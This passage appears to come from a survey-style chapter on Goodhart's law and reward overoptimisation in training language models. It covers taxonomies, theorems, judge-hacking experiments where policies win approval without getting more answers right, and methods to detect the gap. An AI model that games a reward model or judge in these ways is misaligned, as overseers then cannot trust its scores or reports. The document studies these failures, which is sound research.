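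One version is *model insufficiency*, where the developer has fitted too simple a relationship. Suppose that answers of $w$ hundred words get an average grade of $2w - 0.1w^2$, and that the developer has only looked at answers of 100 to 500 words. Over that range the grade rises from 1.9 to 7.5, and a straight line fits it well because the squared term is small. But the grade peaks at 10 for a 1,000-word answer and falls back to zero at 2,000 words.

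The other version is a *change in regime*, where the developer has learned the correct relationship for the observed range, but a different process takes over beyond it. For example, a model that has run out of things to write may start repeating itself, and studying 300-word answers would not reveal how bad the repetition gets. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

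Unlike regressional Goodhart, both versions can make further optimisation harmful.

### Causal Goodhart

So far the developer has only chosen among answers that the model would have written anyway. Causal Goodhart begins when the developer intervenes, for example by instructing the model to write at least 800 words. Answers are then long because of the instruction instead of because they are thorough, so length is no longer evidence of thoroughness. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *metric manipulation*.

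An intervention can also act on something between the goal and the proxy. For example, good answers make more points, which makes them longer. If the developer demands exactly ten points, the answers will get longer, but the extra points may be worthless.

The intervention can also act on a cause shared by the proxy and the goal. Suppose that giving the model more time to think improves its answers and also makes them longer. If the developer sets the thinking time to the maximum for every question, quality may well improve. But thinking time then no longer differs between answers, so the remaining differences in length come from other sources, and length is a poorer guide for any further selection.

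Holding thinking time constant weakens the link between quality and length, even if the developer knows exactly how all three are related.

### Adversarial Goodhart

The last mechanism needs another party with its own goals. Suppose the developer collects answers from a public website and keeps the longest ones as training data. A company that knows this can post very long answers that mention its product. Manheim and Garrabrant model the situation with two metrics:

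$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad\qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The developer selects for $M_R$, which combines the developer's goal $G_R$ with an unrelated quantity $X$, here padding. The company selects for $M_A$, so it provides answers that have a lot of padding and also serve its own goal $G_A$. Padding ordinarily has nothing to do with the product. But when the developer selects for length, many of the answers it selects are padded ones from the company, which also contain the advertisement.

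A party may also behave this way because the developer pays it to. If the developer pays writers by the word, they will pad their answers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

It is unclear whether a language model in training belongs in the adversarial category. Like the paid writers, it pads its answers more because padding is rewarded. But it may have no goals of its own, in which case training has simply made padded answers more probable. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. Both criticisms seem fair. An adversary does its damage through the other three mechanisms,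 as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. And when the noise is normally distributed, the relationship between the proxy and the goal does not really collapse, because the regression formula holds at every score.

### Proxies that leave something out

The taxonomy describes how a proxy can fail but doesn't predict when one will. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which optimisation is certain to become harmful. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point increasing one means reducing another. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine optimises it as far as it can.

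If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If any were above its minimum, the machine could still raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the proxy.

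Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each while diversity and well-being start at 7 each. This uses the whole budget and gives a utility of 16. As the machine moves resources into revenue and engagement, utility rises until it reaches 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the machine continues. It stops when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than the initial 16.

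The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call *sensitivity*, which is how much utility a little more of an attribute adds relative to the resources it takes. At the start, revenue is scarce and easy to increase, so moving resources towards it raises utility. After the four attributes reach the same level, each further gain in revenue is worth less than the well-being lost to it. The designers measured revenue and engagement correctly throughout.

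In this example the loss is limited because the attributes cannot go below zero. The main theorem covers worse cases, in which utility eventually falls below any chosen level. This happens if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result holds for any machine that optimises the proxy completely, and for any choice of attributes that leaves something out.

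For the question-answering model, the scarce resource might be the reader's attention. Optimising a proxy that counts facts but ignores clarity will at first improve answers that contain too few facts, but will later add so many that the answers become hard to follow. The theorem does not show how soon this happens, and it does not apply where the omitted qualities do not compete with the included ones. For example, if a model can become more accurate without becoming less clear, optimising a proxy that covers only accuracy may do no harm.

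### Errors with heavy tails

Developers usually try to limit such damage with the KL penalty, which penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating an answer by one point therefore multiplies its probability relative to the others by about 22,000. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF in the same way and argues that it can amplify reward misspecification when the learned reward is misaligned with true quality.

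Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the protection the penalty gives depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors. They write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding $x$, written $\bar{F}(x)$, shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\frac{\bar{F}(x)}{e^{-sx}} \to \infty \ \text{ as } x \text{ grows, however small the rate } s > 0$$

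If the starting policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail, then for any average score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that average within that limit. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and keeps relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The scores above the threshold add at least about $c$ to the average, because each exceeds $t$. The KL divergence from the starting policy is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those scores increased. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises.

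The table shows what is needed to raise the average proxy score by about 10 or more, for a heavy tail $\bar{F}(t) = t^{-3}$ and a light tail $\bar{F}(t) = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy with the heavy-tailed proxy gives the same answers as before 99,999 times in 100,000, and once gives an answer that the proxy vastly overrates. This makes the average proxy score very high but barely changes the average true value. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the result is only as bad as not optimising at all.

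They find the same contrast when outcomes are selected by a score threshold. Suppose the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the selected outcomes may rise at first, but it returns to its unselected level as the threshold increases, because a very high score is almost always due to a huge error. If the error has a light enough tail, such as a normal one, and the true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit.

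The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find them. A bounded or light-tailed reward rules them out. To see which kind of reward developers have in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

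They also used a method for finding adversarial inputs to search for texts that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence from that model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't exclude heavier tails elsewhere.

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, overoptimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the open ones too.

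Dependence between the proxy's error and the true value can produce a Goodhart curve even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality and its error has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal. The proxy has a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the mean, and no error for all others. Only middling answers can then score above their true value, and at high thresholds they outnumber the excellent ones. The mean true value works out to about 0.74 for answers that score above 1, but only about 0.34 for those that score above 3.

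### A geometric explanation

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the same curve for agents that take a sequence of actions, without assuming anything about random errors. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

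Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it is a linear function of the frequencies. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.

In this picture each reward function is a direction, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the solid. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward until the policy reaches a face of the solid. The policy then has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

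Suppose an employer wants a walker to go north-east but pays for distance gained to the east. Each metre the walker goes east is also about 0.71 metres of progress north-east. Then the walker meets a wall that runs 60 degrees south of east. Following the wall still gains half a metre to the east per metre walked, so the walker follows it, but each metre now loses about 0.26 metres of progress north-east. If the wall had run closer to east, or the angle between the two directions had been smaller, the walker could have kept making progress in both.

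A policy may reach many faces on its way to the optimum, and it changes direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. Late in optimisation, the path gets closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

They tested how common such falls are in small simulated environments. These included grids with sides of 2 to 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, branching trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transitions. In each run they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at various distances from it. They then raised the optimisation pressure step by step, from a policy that acts at random to one that is optimal for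 the proxy. To measure the damage they scaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and computed the *normalised drop height*:

$$\text{NDH} = \max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} J_{R_0}(\pi_\lambda) - J_{R_0}(\pi_1)$$

Here $J_{R_0}(\pi_\lambda)$ is the true reward of the policy obtained at pressure $\lambda$, and $\lambda = 1$ is full optimisation. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Training agents to give less weight to future rewards made the drops less severe.

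This shows that reversals can happen without neural networks or noisy human judges. The 19.3% figure does not transfer to other settings, because it counts every drop, however small, and depends on how the researchers sampled environments and rewards. Developers choose a proxy because it seems to match what they want, whereas the researchers made theirs by blending in a random reward. Training a language model is also probably very different from steepest ascent through a small solid. Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry to derive a rule for stopping training early, but the rule requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and nobody can write down the true reward.

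### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

A developer might hope to avoid all this by finding a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never conflicts with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is nearly impossible. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

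$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy improves one and worsens the other. If no such change exists, they are *unhackable*. A reward that gives all policies the same value is unhackable with any other, but it is useless, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial.

Their theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions at random. On this set, a non-trivial proxy and a non-trivial true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. This is because, in the geometric picture, if the two reward directions differ at all, there is always room inside the solid to move slightly forwards along one and slightly backwards along the other. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible proxy reward, or only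 those that act almost without randomness.

Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on whether policies may act at random, as a cleaning-robot example from Skalse and colleagues shows. The owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, at 1 each. If the robot must decide for certain which rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning more of the rewarded rooms never means cleaning fewer rooms in total. If the robot can act at random, it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. Switching to always cleaning just the attic would raise the proxy reward to 1 but lower the value to the owner to 1, so the proxy is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there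 is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, but a language model has infinitely many possible policies.

The theorem means that no developer can guarantee that a simplified reward is safe whatever path training takes. It does not show that training will go wrong, and Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss in true reward is tiny and no training run would ever find that pair. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which makes the dishwashing reward hackable without making it dangerous.

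Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", and recommend using them only to produce policies that are then validated. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion goes further than their theorem supports. Moderate optimisation of a hackable proxy often improves the true objective, as in the rising part of every Goodhart curve.

### Approximation or generalisation

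In an online discussion of the work by Karwowski and colleagues, one reader objected that it misses the central problem, which is that Goodhart's law is about failures of generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any outcome. The outcome with the highest proxy score is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best outcome, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the second by at most $\varepsilon$. A proxy that is approximately right everywhere is therefore safe to optimise. In the familiar disasters, the proxy was not even approximately right. For example, once people were farming snakes to collect a bounty, the number of dead snakes had nothing to do with what the authorities wanted.

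One of the paper's authors replied that the angle between two rewards depends on every state and action, including those that ordinary behaviour never reaches. Two rewards can therefore agree on everything people have observed and still be far apart. By this measure, the bounty was never close to the authorities' goal, though it looked close until people started farming snakes.

The objection holds for severe harm. The $2\varepsilon$ bound means that a large loss requires a large error somewhere. If the developer has checked the proxy thoroughly on ordinary answers, the large error must lie outside the range checked, which is extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart is a failure of approximation, but it only makes progress slower than it looks. The bound gives little assurance in practice, because no one can check a reward model on every possible text.

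As a general account, though, the objection leaves out proxies with known omissions. The recommendation system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example ignored well-being from the start, and its designers knew that. They could have found the fault before any optimisation, without seeing an unfamiliar outcome, by comparing two ordinary rankings with equal revenue and engagement but different effects on well-being. The developer in the length example, however, couldn't learn what happens at 3,000 words by comparing 300-word answers. Somebody would have to read some of the long answers that optimisation produces.

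## Detecting the failure when the true objective is unavailable

Somebody who reads those long answers still has to decide whether they are worse than the short ones. On a task without an exact reward, this can look impossible:

1. Goodhart's law concerns a gap between the proxy and the true objective.
2. To see the gap, an experimenter has to measure the true objective.
3. On these tasks nobody can write the true objective down.
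4. So nobody can see the gap.

People can measure some objectives that they can't write down. The BASALT judges, for example, had no formula for a well-built house, but they rated the human players far above every agent. Experiments may therefore be able to show overoptimisation on tasks like this, where people worry about it most.

The second premise is also too strong, because an imperfect measure can still be useful. Suppose a developer trains a policy to write plain-language summaries of medical papers, using a judge model to supply the reward. The true objective is roughly that a patient who reads the summary understands what the study found and how far to trust it. Doctors rate some summaries out of ten, and their ratings have a standard deviation of two points. The average of 400 ratings then has a standard error of 0.1, so a fall of half a point between two stages of training would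 be easy to detect. Averaging doesn't reduce the doctors' systematic errors, but those matter here mainly if the judge model shares them.

The measure also doesn't have to be available during training. Doctors can't score every summary that a training run produces, but they can score a few hundred from each of ten saved copies of the policy. The experimenter has to keep the doctors' ratings out of training, because a measure that training optimises is a proxy.

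The argument holds only if every available measure has the same systematic error as the proxy. In that case, the gap between the proxy and the true objective can't be detected. An experiment is therefore only as convincing as the reasons to think its reference standard lacks the proxy's faults, and experimenters have defended their standards in several ways.

### Declaring something to be the truth

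One way to detect the failure is to choose a stand-in for the true objective. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. An experimenter could do the same for the medical summaries, and could then measure the true reward exactly and with little work at any level of optimisation pressure. This assumes that a proxy departs from the stand-in in much the same way as it departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues warn that this may not hold, because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If they are, the experiment probably understates the problem.

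Another way is to use a task that has an answer key and hide the key from the judge that provides the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a policy on school mathematics problems using a judge that saw each question and answer but no solution. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the key stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded matches with the key instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

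Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed written reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the policy answered correctly about 84% of the time before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points. A judge can over-credit only wrong answers, so a policy that makes few mistakes has few chances to exploit the judge.

For the summaries, the hidden key could be a list of facts from each paper, such as the number of patients and whether the drug beat the placebo. Using such a key assumes that the checkable part of the task fails when the rest does, but a summary could get every listed fact right and still be unreadable. Experimenters can also plant a known flaw in the proxy so that they know what to look for.

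### A stronger judge

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, using a small OpenAI model as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger Anthropic model graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so it was practical for periodic checks but not for training. The same setup would suit the medical summaries, especially if the stronger judge were given the full paper.

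This assumes that the two judges mostly make different mistakes. Choosing a judge from another developer helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

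$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of sentences that people also disagreed about. Still, Kohli also found about two effective votes in a different kind of task, where the judges compared pairs of answers.

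An experimenter can check a judge against people before relying on it. For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses without knowing which model or training step each came from. Agreement between the judge and the researchers was 0.786, where 1 is perfect, and agreement among the researchers was 0.807. The judge tended to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than the researchers did, so they trusted its scores to track changes during training but not to measure absolute levels of harm. Hiding the training step was a good precaution because a rater who expects late outputs to be worse may mark them down.

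### Experts, or people with more time

When people supply the reference standard, the experimenter needs some reason to think that they see what the proxy misses. A design called *sandwiching* provides one by using a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model by any method, but they can't get help from the experts or use anything the experts have written. The experts only judge how well the non-experts did, at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the design in full, following a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra.

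Sandwiching is meant to test methods of supervising AI, but the same roles suit an experiment on Goodhart's law, with the non-experts' approval as the proxy and the experts' verdict as the reference standard. For the medical summaries, members of the public could rate each summary without seeing the paper, and the experimenter would train the policy on their ratings. Clinicians who had read the paper would then grade summaries from each stage of training.

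In one of their tasks, Bowman and colleagues turned competent readers into non-experts by giving them five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A reference standard was easy to obtain because the dataset already had answers from people who had read the whole story. With help from an unreliable chat model, participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points on this task and on a set of exam questions, and beat their own unaided results by up to 36 percentage points. The samples were small, with 100 questions and four participants' results per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task who did far better unaided than the others and so did not count as a non-expert.

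*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a version closer to a fuzzy task. Its users have an intention they can't fully specify, and an expert who took no part in the writing judges how well the finished document matches that intention.

The design assumes that experts are right where non-experts go wrong. If clinicians miss the same overstated claims as the public, their grades will rise along with the proxy. The design also needs someone who is better at the task than the model, and such people become harder to find as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over consulting a model that was already highly accurate.

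### A second predictor trained on different data

Chemists who search for new drugs by computer face the same difficulty. Making and testing each molecule would take far too long, so they train a model on laboratory results to predict which molecules will be active against a disease target. A program then proposes molecules and keeps changing them to raise the prediction.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, checked the score being optimised against the scores of other predictors. They split each dataset in half and trained three models of the same type. The first was trained on one half and guided the search. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, so if a molecule scored well only on the first model, its score came from quirks of that model. The third was trained on the other half, so it could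 also reveal scores that came from quirks of the first half's data. During the search, the first model's score climbed, while the other two scores levelled off far below it and sometimes fell.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, found that the predictors in this apparent case of overoptimisation had disagreed from the start. They tested the predictors on original molecules held out from training. On one dataset, the molecules that the guiding model rated highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored below 0.2 with a control model trained on the other half of the data. The datasets had fewer than 900 molecules each, and one had only 40 active ones. Langevin and colleagues then estimated the range of control scores to expect for each guiding score, and the molecules found by the search did not fall below it.

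Langevin and colleagues concluded that the failure came from the predictors, not the search. A more accurate conclusion is that the search need not have found any new errors, since regressional Goodhart occurs even among ordinary molecules. The large gap disappeared in two further tasks whose predictors agreed at the outset. However, Langevin and colleagues had also changed the molecules from which the search began, so better predictors may not be the only reason.

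For the medical summaries, the experimenter would split the human ratings in half, train a reward model on each half, optimise against one and track the scores from the other. Before optimising, the experimenter should compare the two models on ordinary summaries that neither has seen, to measure how much they already disagree. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of language-model judges, corrects for the starting level in a similar way, by counting only the rise in wrongly accepted answers since the first step.

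The second predictor can reveal errors specific to one model or one sample, but not a preference for confident prose shared by all the raters, because both halves of the data contain it. In the tasks where Langevin's predictors agreed, one of the search programs still produced molecules that no chemist would want, including long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds.

A harder test is to check the results with an independent predictor built on different principles. In *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026), 53% of the effort in a search for small antibody-like proteins went to one template because one structure-prediction model scored it highly. None of the resulting designs passed a check by a second model. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) reports a more reassuring case, in which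 the search for molecules used one scoring program and an independent program then scored the best 50. For two starting molecules, these averaged 6.29 and 6.23 on the independent program, against 5.91 and 5.51 for a rival method. These figures compare the methods only at the end of the search, so they can't show whether the independent score had peaked earlier.

The check may also be inaccurate. *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) used laboratory measurements to test three predictors that researchers had treated as ground truth for protein design. All three did badly on proteins outside their training data, and two did badly even on the training data.

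### Waiting for the outcome

Laboratory results avoid some of these problems. *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery*, a review, describes one project in which chemists made nine of the molecules a program had designed, and eight bound to the intended target. The review adds that most of the methods it covers have never been tested this way.

Medical summaries could be tested the same way, by giving them to patients and asking a week later what the study found. This assumes that what patients remember depends mainly on the summary and is close to what the developer wanted. Eight successes out of nine show that the search worked at one level of optimisation pressure. To find out whether more pressure would do harm, chemists would have to make and compare molecules from weakly and strongly optimised batches. Even then, binding to a target is only a proxy for curing a patient. Developers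 also can't wait for the outcome if a task is unsafe to verify.

### Whether a biased judge can explain the curves

Most recent experiments rely on a stronger judge, which may itself be biased. In their medical experiment, Yang and colleagues found that the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. They argue that a fixed bias can't explain this divergence, because it would shift a judge's whole curve up or down.

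To see why, let $Q(t)$ be the average true quality at step $t$, and let a judge's average score be $S(t) = Q(t) + b$, with a constant bias $b$. Between any two steps,

$$S(t_2) - S(t_1) = Q(t_2) - Q(t_1)$$

If both judges had constant biases, their curves would be parallel however far apart they were, so Yang and colleagues draw conclusions only from the divergence between the curves, not from the size of the gap.

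The argument is valid, but it shows only that at least one bias changed. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points, and we can't tell from the curves alone how much each judge contributed to that change. If the stronger judge had become harsher towards the new style of answer, its curve could have fallen without any loss of quality. Yang and colleagues concede that their claims would not hold if the bias depended on the outputs. They therefore also looked at the answers, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A real decline in quality is therefore the more likely explanation.

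A judge's bias can depend on the outputs even if its standards never change. Suppose two judges pass or fail medical summaries. The lenient one passes any summary with a true quality of at least 4 out of 10, and the strict one requires at least 7. Early in training, half the summaries have a true quality of 3 and half have 8, so both judges pass 50%. Later, every summary has a true quality of 6, so the lenient judge passes all of them and the strict judge passes none. Their pass-rate curves have diverged, even though average quality has risen from 5.5 to 6. This could happen in a real experiment because rubric criteria are pass-or-fail.

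The opposite mistake is more worrying. If both judges have a bias that grows during training, their curves rise together while quality stays the same. Zhou observed this by having models from other families regrade the policy's answers before and after training, then checking their grades against the answer key. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Zhou's error rates for one of three runs and an accuracy of about 20%.

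| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 65% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 81% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 54% | 58% |

An experimenter who lacked the key and used Gemma as the reference standard would have seen both curves rise and reported that training worked. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found the same pattern of rising approval and flat accuracy with fixed judges separate from the policy.

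Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that some policies also earned very high scores from the much stronger reference judge, and from another judge on a public benchmark, with outputs that no user would want. They discovered this by reading the outputs. Curves that rise together are therefore only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, although diverging curves are fairly good evidence that something has.

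### The gap that remains

Each of these designs compares the proxy with another measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimisation has a second source, the mismatch between the labels an experiment treats as true and what people intend, and that their set-up does not capture it. Comparisons with clinicians' grades or patients' answers a week later do not capture it either. An experimenter who doubts the clinicians' grades can check them against a further measure, but that measure will also need to be justified. A medical summary could satisfy the clinicians on every point of fact, and its reader could pass the test a week later and still be no better able to decide whether to take the drug.

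## Experiments with a reward model in place of people

Finding where optimisation starts to do harm takes far more measurements than clinicians or crowdworkers can supply. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating one reward model's scores as the true reward. Most later measurements of overoptimisation copy their design.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models that answered a broad range of written instructions. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations. The reference standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. It scored pairs of the policy's answers, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters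 on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty in others.

As the KL divergence grew, the reference score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two simple formulas describe the reference score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, they are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

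for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. $R$ is the average gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the reference score. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Both take different values for different methods and proxies.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n. The slope of the curve is $1 - 0.4d$, so it peaks at $d = 2.5$. The KL divergence there is $d^2 = 6.25$ nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers.

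| Answers drawn | KL (nats) | $d$ | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred draws, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak. The developer would lose the whole gain only at $d = 5$, which takes about 200 billion draws. With coefficients like these, drawing too many answers wastes a lot of computing but does little harm.

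Reinforcement learning can do much more damage because it can move the policy further from its starting point. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the score peaks at 1.8 at about 20 nats, and the gain falls to zero at about 148 nats, which a long training run can reach. The formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues think it probably fails near that point. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

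The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction, because a formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many curves after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats). They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new scores well. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was less strict, because they had already seen the longer runs when they chose that formula. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

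### What changes the curve

Larger proxies gave higher peak scores. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. The researchers could therefore predict the peak score from a proxy's size.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the preferred answer. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the reference score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The coefficients followed no clean pattern as the amount of data changed, so this part of the experiment did not produce a law.

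A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak reference score at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, with almost the same gap between proxy and reference scores, although a more capable policy could plausibly find a proxy's faults sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and both are very small by current standards.

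KL divergence grows much faster in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, so saying that harm begins at 10 nats means little without specifying the method. In Gao's reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods differed somewhat even at equal proxy scores, since reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and reference scores but reached a higher peak reference score.

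### Reading the coefficients

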